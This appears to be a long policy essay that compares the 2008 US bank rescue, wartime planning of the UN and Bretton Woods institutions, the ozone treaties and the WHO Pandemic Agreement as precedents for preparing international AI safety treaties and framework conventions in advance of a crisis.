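In February 2008 the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, asked his staff to explore emergency options with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, according to a history of the rescue from the think tank Brookings (2018). The work became urgent in mid-March, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend. Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo that went through more than a dozen versions by the end of April. It was nicknamed "Break the Glass", after fire alarms meant only for emergencies. Paulson took both men to discuss it with Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal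 Reserve, that April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

The memo offered four options:

1. The government could buy the banks' bad assets, which were mostly securities based on mortgages.
2. It could leave those assets with the banks and insure them against losses.
3. It could buy stakes in the banks, which would give them more capital to absorb losses.
4. It could refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers defaulted and the securities recovered.

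Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a $500 billion fund. Outside economists were predicting that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. The two officials thought the fund would roughly cover the damage if it was used for a mix of purchases and capital injections while banks also raised private money.

All four options needed a new law, and Treasury officials saw no chance of getting one. The economy was still growing in the spring of 2008, and the government had just begun to send out tax rebates to support it. Swagel calls it "unimaginable" that Congress would have approved the fund then, and "doubly unimaginable" that it would have created one to hold in reserve. Paulson and Bernanke could make the request only when they could honestly say the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

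Congress did legislate before the worst of the crisis when a smaller, more visible problem made that possible. In July, it granted emergency powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies whose share prices were falling. Paulson had asked for the powers, hoping their existence would calm the markets. The government used them on 7 September, less than six weeks after they became law, and took control of the companies without having to go back to Congress.

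### Three pages and $700 billion

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Investors withdrew about $200 billion in two weeks from money market funds, which many people had considered as safe as cash. When Treasury staff looked for a broader response, they returned to options from the memo. Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders on 18 September, and two days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal.

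The Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets over two years, on terms its secretary would choose. Section 8 of its draft bill would have made his decisions "nonreviewable" by any court or administrative agency. Swagel insists that the Treasury meant the text as a starting point for negotiation, but concedes that sending something so sparse was a communication mistake. The House of Representatives rejected an expanded bill on 29 September, and the S&P 500 share index fell by almost 9% that day. Congress passed an amended version on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman failed.

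The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and preserved the broad power to spend $700 billion, although Congress released the money in stages. It also added a special inspector general, a congressional oversight panel, limits on executive pay, a right for the government to share in the firms' later gains, and a ban on "unjust enrichment". The ban in effect stopped investors from buying bad assets from banks and later selling them to the Treasury at a profit. Swagel thinks this was counterproductive, because the programme was supposed to get those assets off the banks' books.

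Within weeks the Treasury had abandoned its main plan to buy banks' assets and was buying stakes in the banks instead. Markets had kept falling after the law passed, and buying stakes strengthened banks more directly. Economists writing for Brookings (2008) pointed out that the law already allowed this, whatever Congress had intended, because it let the Treasury buy securities that banks issued to raise capital. The Treasury eventually put capital into nearly 700 lenders, according to a Brookings history (2018).

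Swagel maintains that Paulson did intend to buy assets. He also writes that Congress would never have approved capital injections, because House Republicans would have refused to let the government own much of the banking system and Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular bill without them. If both claims are true, legislators voted for one policy and got another that they would have rejected. The Treasury explained the change badly, which Swagel says fed hostility to the whole programme. Six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

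### What preparation saved

The Treasury's plan reached Congress five days after Lehman failed, while the nuclear conventions took five months, largely because they involved dozens of governments rather than one legislature. The memo mainly saved officials from working out the economics during a panic. They had also considered four options, so they could switch to another when the first no longer seemed adequate. A draft treaty built around a single measure, such as a compute cap, would not let negotiators do that.

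But the people who had to approve the rescue had never discussed the memo. They objected mainly to matters that its economic options did not settle, such as who would supervise the secretary, what bankers could earn and what taxpayers would get in return. The IAEA's experts, by contrast, had worked in groups open to all member states and published the results, so governments could study the terms before the accident. Blix knew of no member that opposed the conventions, although several wanted them to go further.

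The nuclear guidelines probably saved less time than they took to produce. Nearly three years passed between the Board's request in 1982 and the second publication in 1985, but much of that was spent waiting for meetings and approvals. The experts who wrote the assistance guidelines met for five days. Under pressure, governments might have produced something similar in a few extra weeks. The guidelines may have had more influence on which subjects the treaties covered. Guidelines on warnings and assistance were ready, so governments adopted treaties on those subjects while Chernobyl had their full attention, and accident prevention had to wait. An AI incident could likewise produce a quick agreement on reporting incidents and leave rules on developing dangerous models for another decade.

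Secrecy also had a drawback in 2008. To get their law, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell the country that its financial system was in danger of collapse. Swagel believes the warning must have contributed to the sudden fall in spending that followed, though he cannot say how much. Publishing the Treasury's memo in April would not have avoided that warning, and might have started the panic early. But the Treasury could have drafted the rules on oversight, pay and court review that spring, because writing them did not require a vote.

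## Wartime planning of the United Nations and the Bretton Woods institutions

The US State Department spent more than five years preparing for the United Nations, from a first committee in December 1939 to the conference that completed the Charter in 1945. A smaller group at the Treasury spent two and a half years planning what became the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which finances reconstruction and development. Delegates agreed on both institutions at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Both planning efforts took much longer than the few weeks US Treasury officials needed in 2008 to work out options for rescuing the banks.

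The UN Charter and the Bretton Woods agreements are probably the most ambitious agreements that governments have ever adopted from texts written in advance. However, the planners started after the war had begun and were preparing for its end, so these are not quite examples of preparing before a crisis.

### The State Department's committees

Secretary of State Cordell Hull created the first committee at the urging of his adviser Leo Pasvolsky, an economist. Until early 1941 its work included planning for a German victory, according to *The Master, the Maverick, and the Machine* (2009). Detailed planning started only after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when Roosevelt approved a new committee. Hull's deputy and rival, Sumner Welles, took charge of it while Hull was away from Washington.

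O'Sullivan's *Sumner Welles, Postwar Planning and the Quest for a New World Order* gives the fullest account of what followed. Welles invited officials, academics and a New York Times columnist, and soon added senators and representatives from both parties. Roosevelt told him to prepare several answers to each problem so that, when the time came, the president could "reach into a basket and fish out a number of solutions". In 2008, Henry Paulson's staff prepared a similar but much smaller set of options for him.

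A subcommittee on international organisation met 45 times between July 1942 and June 1943, usually on Saturday mornings in Welles's office. Several members wrote their own plans for a world body. They then went through the Covenant of the League of Nations, the organisation founded after the First World War, article by article to work out why it had failed. The resulting draft had a small council led by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, an assembly of all members, a court, and a long list of economic and social agencies.

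Welles also wanted regional councils, a strong military arm and international supervision of all colonies, but he got none of these in the form he wanted. His rivals used reports about his private life to force him out in August 1943. Hull feared that regional councils would let European and Asian powers interfere in the Americas, so he had Pasvolsky remove them from the draft. According to O'Sullivan, Pasvolsky's version otherwise differed little from the earlier one. The draft could survive its main author's departure because it belonged to a government department, but the parts that depended on his personal influence were much less secure.

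In December 1943 a small group around Hull wrote a new outline in two weeks, which they could hardly have done without the earlier work. Hull sent it to the White House with the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1943), and Roosevelt initialled the outline "OK FDR" the following February. The group openly marked the questions they could not settle. For the council's most serious decisions, they offered two voting rules, with the alternative in square brackets. One required all four great powers to agree. The other required only three, and came with three versions of what an outvoted power would have to do: obey the decision, obey only if it had abstained, or merely not obstruct the decision.

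Roosevelt could approve the plan with its central rule still in brackets, meaning undecided, and his negotiators knew exactly which choice remained. Few of the people now drafting AI treaties would want to publish a text in that state, though.

### What Dumbarton Oaks settled and left open

The four powers met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from 21 August to 7 October 1944. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and refused to meet with China, so the British and Americans negotiated first with the Soviets and then with the Chinese, who by then had little left to change. State Department records show that the Soviet phase lasted more than five weeks and the Chinese phase nine days.

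The negotiators worked largely from an American draft of 18 July. Haynes and Ignatieff's *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations* reports that the resulting Proposals kept all of the draft's essential provisions. The US government published the Proposals two days after the talks ended, and newspapers printed them, one under the headline *Delegates from Big Four Powers at Dumbarton Oaks, Offer Tentative Plan* (1944).

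The Proposals settled most of the structure that the UN still has. The Security Council would have five permanent members, including France "in due course", and six elected ones. Every member of the organisation would have to carry out the Council's decisions. In the General Assembly each state would have one vote, and important questions would need a two-thirds majority. Wright (1945) compared the two texts for the Senate in *The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and the League of Nations Covenant* and pointed out that the League's Assembly had normally needed unanimity. He also noted that the new Assembly could not make recommendations on a security matter while the Council was dealing with it, so the Council could block such recommendations by taking the matter up.

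The published text omitted the Council's voting rules, with a note that they were still under consideration. All sides accepted that the great powers would have some kind of veto. A year earlier Pasvolsky (1943), in *The Secretary of State's Special Assistant (Pasvolsky) to the Secretary of State*, had thought it clear that each of them would insist on one where its vital interests were at stake. The Soviet delegation held that a great power could use its veto in a dispute to which it was a party, and the British and American delegations disagreed.

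Roosevelt offered a compromise in December, and Stalin and Churchill agreed to it at Yalta in February 1945. Procedural decisions would need any seven of the Council's eleven votes, and all other decisions would need seven votes that included every permanent member's. A party to a dispute had to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but a permanent member could still veto sanctions or the use of force against itself. Later printings of the October text, such as Teaching American History's *Proposals for the Establishment of a General International Organization* (1944), fill the gap with this formula, which makes the text look more complete than it was.

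An AI agreement would raise a similar question. If an international network of safety institutes can halt the training of a dangerous model, as the proposed conditional AI safety treaty would allow, the US and Chinese governments will both ask whether they can block a halt to their own companies' work. Technical drafters cannot settle that question, but they can write out the possible rules and their consequences so that the two countries' leaders can choose among them in an afternoon.

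The other large gap was colonies, which Gilchrist, in *Colonial Questions at the San Francisco Conference*, calls the most important subject in the League Covenant that the Proposals left out. The difficulty lay partly within the American government. According to the State Department's *List of papers*, the military chiefs objected even to discussing international trusteeship until late February 1945, and then dropped their objection only under certain conditions.

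### What the smaller states changed at San Francisco

Delegates of fifty governments met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945. Their agenda was the Dumbarton Oaks Proposals, with later additions and amendments, according to the State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor*. France refused to co-sponsor the conference because the Soviet Union would not accept an invitation that acknowledged France's right to propose amendments. The United Nations Conference on International Organization's *Amendments Proposed by the Governments* (1945) includes changes that the four sponsors agreed on and submitted jointly in early May. The Nation's *San Francisco Conference* compared the event to a tug-of-war between five great states and a crowd of small ones.

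The smaller countries lost on the questions that mattered most to the five major powers. A committee voted to keep the Council at eleven members, which the press report *World Security* described as a rebuff to the smaller countries. Australia tried to remove the veto from decisions on peaceful settlement and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, who had joined Welles's planning committee in 1942, tore up a copy of the draft charter in front of the delegates to show them that defeating the veto would destroy the charter.

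Smaller states did better when they asked for additions:

- The Economic and Social Council became one of the UN's principal organs, and members pledged to promote full employment, which Australia in particular wanted.
- The Charter gained a Trusteeship Council and a declaration of duties towards all peoples without self-government.
- The General Assembly won the right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, although it still could not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council was handling.
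- States outside the Council could take part in its decisions about using their troops, a Canadian demand.
- Men and women became equally eligible for posts in the organisation.
- A new article provided for a conference to review the whole Charter.

Latin American governments won perhaps the most important change. They had just agreed on a regional defence arrangement, and the Proposals would have forbidden regional enforcement action without the Council's permission, which any permanent member could veto. They pressed for a guarantee, and the Charter now recognises a right of individual and collective self-defence that states can use until the Council acts. NATO later relied on this right. Much of the regionalism that Hull had removed from the draft returned at the conference because the states that wanted it could now take part in the negotiations.

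The Charter could enter into force only after all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. They had done so by 24 October 1945, less than four months after the signing. The US Senate approved it in July by 89 votes to 2.

### The League also had wartime drafts

Roosevelt thought, a little unfairly, that the founders of the League had prepared too little. He told reporters in March 1943 that after the armistice of 1918 "everybody was rushing around trying to dig up things". But a British committee under the judge Lord Phillimore had submitted a draft convention in March 1918, under which members would promise not to go to war before trying arbitration or a conference. Woodrow Wilson's adviser Edward House wrote another draft that July, which Welles's subcommittee studied in 1942. Wilson, the South African minister Jan Smuts and the British minister Robert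 Cecil wrote further drafts. With these drafts to work from, a commission at the Paris peace conference completed its first draft of the Covenant in eleven days.

The prepared texts helped negotiators write the Covenant quickly, but the US Senate kept the United States out of the League. Wilson had discouraged the British from publishing the Phillimore report, and he took no senators to Paris. The Covenant was also the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, so senators could not vote on the League separately from the peace with Germany. In the final vote, in March 1920, 49 senators supported the treaty with reservations attached and 35 opposed it, seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. A majority was therefore willing to join on amended terms, but Wilson had instructed Democrats to reject the reservations, and many of the 35 were Democrats following his instructions.

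Roosevelt's officials did almost the reverse, involving both parties from 1942 and putting the Charter in a treaty of its own. They also presented the Proposals to the public. According to Haynes and Ignatieff, State Department officials filled some 500 speaking engagements between October 1944 and April 1945, compared with 57 speeches in the first half of 1944. The department distributed about 2.1 million publications through more than 400 citizens' groups.

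John Dickey, who ran the campaign, thought that people could still argue about the treaty's contents before the final conference, and that the department could influence which opinions took hold. Once the treaty was signed, in his view, the public should decide only whether they were for or against it. Some of the department's allies complained that the invitation to discuss the plan freely was less sincere than it sounded.

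In January 1945 the campaign gained its most valuable convert when Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator and prominent isolationist, gave the plan measured support. The White House invited him to a meeting within two days, and Roosevelt later made him a delegate to the San Francisco conference. Vandenberg's proposed amendments reached the president in March, early enough to be used.

The campaign probably deserves only part of the credit for the vote of 89 to 2. Americans had spent three and a half years in a war that many blamed on their country's absence from the League, and some senators might have voted yes without the campaign. But the comparison with 1919 suggests that it mattered, because the Senate rejected the League even though a terrible war had just ended and a draft was ready.

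### Keynes, White and the monetary plans

Planning for the postwar monetary system began in 1941. John Maynard Keynes, an economist advising the British Treasury, drafted a plan for an International Clearing Union in September. Harry Dexter White, an official at the US Treasury, began work on a stabilisation fund in December, a week after Pearl Harbor. Both wanted to prevent a return to the 1930s, when countries had devalued their currencies against one another and restricted payments abroad.

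Under Keynes's plan, central banks would hold accounts with the union in a new currency called bancor. A country that bought more abroad than it sold would run up an overdraft, within a limit based on its prewar trade, and the countries it bought from would gain equal credits. No country would have to deposit money first. Countries with large surpluses would pay charges on their credits, as debtors would on their overdrafts, so both would have a reason to balance their trade.

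This suited Britain, which expected to be deep in debt, but American officials saw it as an open-ended commitment. The overdrafts totaled about $26 billion, and if other countries spent theirs on American goods, the United States could end up holding $23 billion in bancor. White's plan had members pay gold and their own currencies into a fund, so no country could lose more than it had put in, which for the United States was roughly $2 billion.

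| Question | Keynes's Clearing Union | White's Stabilisation Fund | The Fund agreed in July 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Overdrafts, with no payment in advance | Contributions in gold and national currencies | Contributions, as White proposed |
| Size | About $26 billion | At least $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Unit | Bancor | Unitas, used for accounts | No new unit; values stated in gold or US dollars |
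| Pressure on surplus countries | Charges on large credits | Rationing of a currency that ran short | Rationing, as White proposed |
| Changing an exchange rate | Small devaluations allowed for countries in lasting deficit | Only with a large majority of votes | Up to 10% freely; more with the Fund's consent |

The British and American governments published their plans in April 1943. Experts then bargained for a year and issued a Joint Statement in April 1944, which settled the main features before the Bretton Woods conference. The statement followed White's plan on contributions and limited liability. The British won more freedom to change exchange rates and a transitional period in which countries could keep their currency controls. Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods from 1 to 22 July. They still disagreed about many points, especially the size of each country's quota, which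 determined both its votes and how much it could borrow.

White's plan prevailed mainly because the United States would be the chief lender. It held more than half of the world's official gold, and Congress would never have accepted Keynes's version. White's staff also ran much of the drafting at the conference. The Joint Statement had expressed the value of currencies in gold alone, and the final text added the US dollar. Keynes's idea of putting pressure on surplus countries survived only in the rule for rationing a scarce currency. The Fund never formally used that rule, even when most of the world was short of dollars in the late 1940s.

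Other governments disliked being presented with American plans. Pasvolsky warned Hull in August 1943 that countries large and small were uneasy about Washington's "single-handed initiative and dominant position" on relief, food and money. Most of them still joined the Bretton Woods institutions because they needed the loans. The Soviet Union took part in the Bretton Woods conference but did not join the institutions.

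The Fund's agreement took effect in December 1945, but its central rules did not work for years. Britain joined while negotiating an American loan of $3.75 billion. The loan required it to let foreigners exchange pounds for dollars from July 1947, but Britain ended this after five weeks because its reserves were draining away. Most Western European currencies became convertible only at the end of 1958. The planners had expected a transition, but a much shorter one. An AI treaty could likewise be in force for a long time before inspectors were able to check anything.

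### The trade charter that failed

Trade was supposed to have its own institution. The United States published proposals for an International Trade Organization in December 1945, and 53 countries signed its charter at Havana in March 1948. Truman sent the charter to Congress in 1949, but his administration gave up on it in December 1950.

The charter of the proposed International Trade Organization might have passed in 1945, but by 1948 it had few enthusiastic supporters. The political mood that had helped the UN Charter pass the Senate was gone. Republicans had won Congress in 1946, and the Cold War had become the US government's main concern. Two years of bargaining had also added many exceptions for developing countries and for governments that wanted to protect employment. American protectionists opposed the trade charter because it would lower tariffs, and business groups that favoured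 free trade opposed it because of the exceptions.

Twenty-three countries negotiated tariff cuts at Geneva in 1947. To protect these cuts until the planned International Trade Organization existed, they took some of the trade rules from its draft charter and put them into a General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The United States, Britain and several others began applying it provisionally in January 1948. Truman did not need a vote in Congress because an existing law let him make tariff agreements. Governments could also keep older laws that conflicted with many of the rules. This provisional arrangement was the main framework for world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

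The lesson for AI is to look for powers that governments already have. If the United States and China could each carry out part of an agreement under their existing laws on chip exports or government contracts, they might apply that part provisionally while the rest waited for ratification. However, a later president could drop it just as easily. GATT lasted partly because exporters in every member country came to depend on it, but no group would so obviously benefit from a limit on training AI models.

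### How an AI crisis would differ

Governments wrote the drafts that succeeded in the 1940s, but they did not write today's most detailed draft AI treaties. Outsiders did contribute in the 1940s. The Council on Foreign Relations, a private institute, ran a planning project for the US government with more than 100 participants and nearly $350,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation. But it gave its advice in confidence to officials who were going to negotiate, and some of its people sat on Welles's committees. This difference would be the easiest to remove, because a dozen officials, legislators and outside experts could start meeting on Saturday mornings without any foreign government's permission.

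The end of the war was also easier to plan for than an AI crisis. By 1943 the Allies could reasonably expect to win within a few years, and they knew roughly which problems victory would bring. Nobody knows whether an AI disaster will happen, when it would happen, or what form it would take. If incidents grew worse over several years, governments could draft agreements during the crisis, as the Allies did during the war. After a sudden disaster they would have months at most, and the response to Chernobyl would be a better precedent.

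Public attention is probably the condition an AI crisis would supply most easily. But Roosevelt's officials took three years to build legislative support, and for the last nine months they had a specific text to discuss. Critics also called the drafting undemocratic. The legislators in Washington and London who have already introduced bills against superintelligence would be natural people to consult now, but an American treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, including many members who have shown no interest in such a ban.

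The distribution of power is the hardest condition to reproduce. In 1945 the United States had money that nearly everyone needed. It brought its main rival, the Soviet Union, into the UN by accepting a veto, and set up the monetary institutions without Soviet participation. Neither approach would work well for a limit on frontier AI. If the United States and China could each veto enforcement against themselves, they might well sign, but the agreement would be weakest against the two countries it most needed to restrain. A compute cap would also need China's participation, whereas a monetary fund could do useful work without the Soviet Union.

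Even with American power behind them, the plans were not fully carried out after the war. Hull had told Roosevelt in a memorandum that the entire design depended on the four great powers cooperating and being willing to use force against aggressors. Within two years of the San Francisco conference, the United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries. Members never concluded the agreements to place armed forces at the Security Council's disposal, which the planners had regarded as the main improvement on the League.

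## Framework conventions that are filled in after a shock

A framework convention leaves its specific limits to later protocols, much as the UN Charter left troop contributions to later agreements. This appeals to people preparing for an AI crisis because governments might accept the first treaty now and add the limits once a shock has created the political will.

### What the first treaty does

According to the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a framework convention normally has three kinds of clause. Some set objectives. Others impose broad duties, such as taking "measures" or developing policies, which bind members from the start but are vague enough for a government to meet with little effort. The third kind creates a conference of the parties, where all the member states meet, and a secretariat to handle administration. Members usually also have to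 report on what they are doing, and the convention sets out how the conference can adopt protocols.

With such a treaty in force, governments facing an AI disaster would already have a forum, voting rules, staff and an agreed description of the problem. They would not have to argue about whom to invite. If members had been reporting on their largest data centres, negotiators would also have that data from the start.

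They would still have to agree on the limits, and each state would have to ratify the protocol as a new treaty. Joining the framework does not commit a state to any protocol, and Villalobos and Maas warn that some governments may ratify the vague treaty and refuse the specific ones. The wait for enough ratifications has varied widely:

| Agreement | Subject | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
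| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | Greenhouse gases | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Cartagena Protocol | Genetically modified organisms | January 2000 | September 2003 | 3 years 7 months |
| Nagoya Protocol | Access to genetic resources | October 2010 | October 2014 | 4 years |
| Paris Agreement | Greenhouse gases | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months |

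The Kyoto Protocol was slow to enter into force because it needed ratification by states responsible for 55% of developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States refused to join, the others had to wait for Russia to ratify. An AI protocol that required both American and Chinese ratification could stall in the same way. The Paris Agreement entered into force quickly, partly because each government sets its own target, so none had to accept a limit chosen by others.

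### The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties are the standard example of a framework that governments filled in quickly. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments began treaty talks in 1982, and by early 1985 they had two rival draft protocols, each of which mainly required the other side to change. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries favoured a ban on most CFC spray cans, which several of them already had at home. The European Community, whose companies had plenty of spare production capacity, proposed a cap on capacity.

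Neither side gave way, so on 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention without limits on CFCs. They also passed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a protocol, with 1987 as the target.

Eight weeks later, on 16 May, British scientists published measurements showing that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) that the scientists had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic, and that satellites had missed the drop because their computers rejected such low readings as errors.

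Formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986 and ended in Montreal on 16 September 1987, thirty months after the Vienna Convention. The Montreal Protocol required members to freeze their use and production of five CFCs and three related chemicals called halons, and then to halve the CFC amounts. Negotiators limited the total amount of the chemicals and let each country decide which uses to cut. They did not adopt the spray-can ban or the capacity cap from the old drafts, though those drafts probably helped by showing which approaches would fail.

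The Vienna Convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The institutions it created, such as its conference of the parties, therefore could not have helped with the Montreal negotiations, which the UN Environment Programme ran under the 1985 resolution. For AI, a firm mandate to negotiate by a fixed date might therefore be as useful as a new conference and secretariat, and governments could agree to such a mandate without ratifying anything.

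### How far the ozone hole moved the negotiators

Accounts differ on whether the ozone hole frightened the world into acting. The familiar account says it did, and *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), gives roughly that version. Benedick regards the protocol as preventive action against a theoretical danger. He told the Senate that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, since it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. No measurements had yet shown a significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live.

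But satellite pictures of the hole appeared in Senate hearings and presentations to diplomats during the talks. The political scientist Karen Litfin wrote of "a sense of crisis" among the people involved, including the negotiators. Both accounts could be true, because delegates could leave the hole out of their calculations and still worry about it. Benedick is a good witness to what delegates argued, but a weaker one to why their governments had become willing to compromise, and as a diplomat he has some reason to prefer a story about foresight. The hole probably made delay harder to defend without changing the numbers in the text much.

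Its effect on the later limits is much clearer. About two weeks after the signing in Montreal, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international scientific panel concluded that CFCs and halons had caused the loss, and that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The models behind the protocol had predicted none of this, but governments now had a treaty they could tighten.

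### Tightening limits without new ratification

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits through a procedure called adjustment. Independent expert panels regularly review the science and the available technology. A member then proposes a change, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before a meeting. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 rules, that majority had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Since 1992 it has had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The new limit binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, unless they withdraw from the protocol.

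The June 1990 meeting in London shows how much time adjustments save. Members used one to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect the following March. They also added new chemicals and created a fund to help poorer countries with their costs, but those changes needed a formal amendment. States had to ratify the amendment, and it entered into force only in August 1992. Members eventually expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90, according to Benedick, but adding chemicals required amendments.

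An AI protocol could make its training compute threshold adjustable in the same way, so that members could lower it within months of a shock. But they could not use the procedure to regulate something the protocol had left out, such as the computing power used to run models after training, so drafters would have to define the controlled activities broadly from the start.

They would also need a voting rule that both Washington and Beijing could accept. If members counted computing power the way the 1987 rules counted CFC consumption, the United States would have a veto and China would not, because the United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. American courts might be another obstacle. In a 2006 case about exemptions for a pesticide, a US appeals court declined to treat a later decision by the protocol's members as enforceable law. The members' decision was not an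 adjustment, but judges could be just as wary if an international conference changed a compute limit.

Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for CFCs, which made stricter limits easier for them to accept. An AI company that had to stop training larger models would have no obvious substitute to sell.

### Was Kigali a draft waiting for its moment?

Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment as an example of a draft that was ready years early. The wait was long, but it is doubtful that the draft was finished. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own proposal later that year. By 2015 governments had four rival proposals, including one from India and one from the European Union.

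That November they agreed to work towards an amendment the following year, and they adopted one in Kigali in October 2016. It gave different groups of countries different baselines and timetables. Long after the first drafts were ready, the negotiators therefore still had to settle the hardest part, which was who would cut, when and by how much.

HFCs do little harm to ozone, though Wilkinson and colleagues also describe the result as an agreement on protecting the ozone layer. Companies had adopted HFCs as substitutes for the older chemicals, and governments wanted to limit them because they are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were not on the protocol's list, so members had to ratify the amendment, which entered into force in January 2019. The United States ratified it in 2022.

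The Kigali Amendment is better evidence for the value of a working treaty body than of a draft. Members of the Montreal Protocol met every year, so supporters could resubmit their proposals until opponents engaged with them. They also had expert panels and a fund that developing countries already relied on. Private AI drafts have no comparable institution to bring them to governments' attention repeatedly.

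### Slow progress on climate and pandemics

The 1992 UN climate convention created a conference, a secretariat and reporting duties, but no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set limits only for developed countries, and global emissions kept rising. Villalobos and Maas cite research suggesting that emissions cuts were delayed partly because the convention lacked concrete duties and means of enforcing them. It is hard to know how much this contributed, because replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs, and a stricter treaty might have had few members.

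The Pandemic Agreement is a more recent warning, because governments wrote it after COVID-19 and still left out the hardest part. According to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a negotiating body in December 2021 and finished the text in April 2025 after 13 formal rounds. They adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025 (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025).

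The agreement still lacks an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which would settle how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs and what they receive in return, such as vaccines, tests or money. The agreement will open for signature only after members adopt this annex, according to WHO, and will enter into force 30 days after 60 countries ratify it.

WHO members were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by May 2026, but gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models. Under the African governments' proposal, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data, and users would accept binding obligations early on. The European Union's proposal would build on existing laboratories and databases and allow more flexible access.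 Both models include legally binding contracts, but the two sides disagree about when companies' obligations should begin and how they should apply to early research.

More than 80 states had submitted draft standard contracts by December 2025, so a lack of prepared text is not the problem. European and other industrialised countries objected that blanket obligations could slow research and lead companies to avoid the system.

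*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what "pathogen with pandemic potential" should mean, and that a few delegations saw no reason to rush. When talks resumed on 2 November, Algeria repeated on behalf of African governments that access and benefit-sharing were inseparable, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). That round ended with the annex unfinished, and members now aim to complete it for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (WHO, 2026). Members cannot start signing and ratifying the agreement until the annex is complete, so even if they meet that target, signing will begin more than seven years after WHO declared the COVID-19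 emergency.

A normal framework convention can enter into force without its protocols, but the Pandemic Agreement cannot enter into force without its annex. This requirement has delayed the rest of the agreement, but it also gives poorer countries leverage, because richer countries would have less reason to compromise on sharing vaccines once they had secured the parts they wanted.

### Proposals for a framework convention on AI

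*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes a convention to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. It lists nine possible protocols. To speed up agreement, it suggests that the convention might create little more than a conference of the parties and leave other institutions to the protocols.

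Their priority is a protocol on public safety, which would sort AI systems into four levels of risk:

- Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence based on international standards.
- Systems with a higher but tolerable risk could be built and run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could build systems with unacceptable risk until better safeguards existed.

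Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would assess which systems exceeded it. If an incident showed that one type of model was more dangerous than experts had thought, members could move it to a stricter level without writing a new treaty. However, scientists cannot yet measure the risk well. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that nuclear plants typically have to keep the yearly chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. They admit that the methods are at an early stage and recommend using the most cautious reasonable estimate. This would encourage developers to improve the science, but it could also put many commercially valuable models in the strictest levels.

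The order of the protocols could also cause trouble. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that putting safety first need not hold back work on benefits, but they expect agreement on the other subjects to take longer. African governments have refused a similar ordering for pathogens. Early in the ozone talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after the London meeting had agreed on the fund for poorer countries. Governments without leading AI companies may well demand a binding promise of benefits before they accept inspections. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that people are more willing to share gains they have not yet received, which is a good reason to make such promises early.

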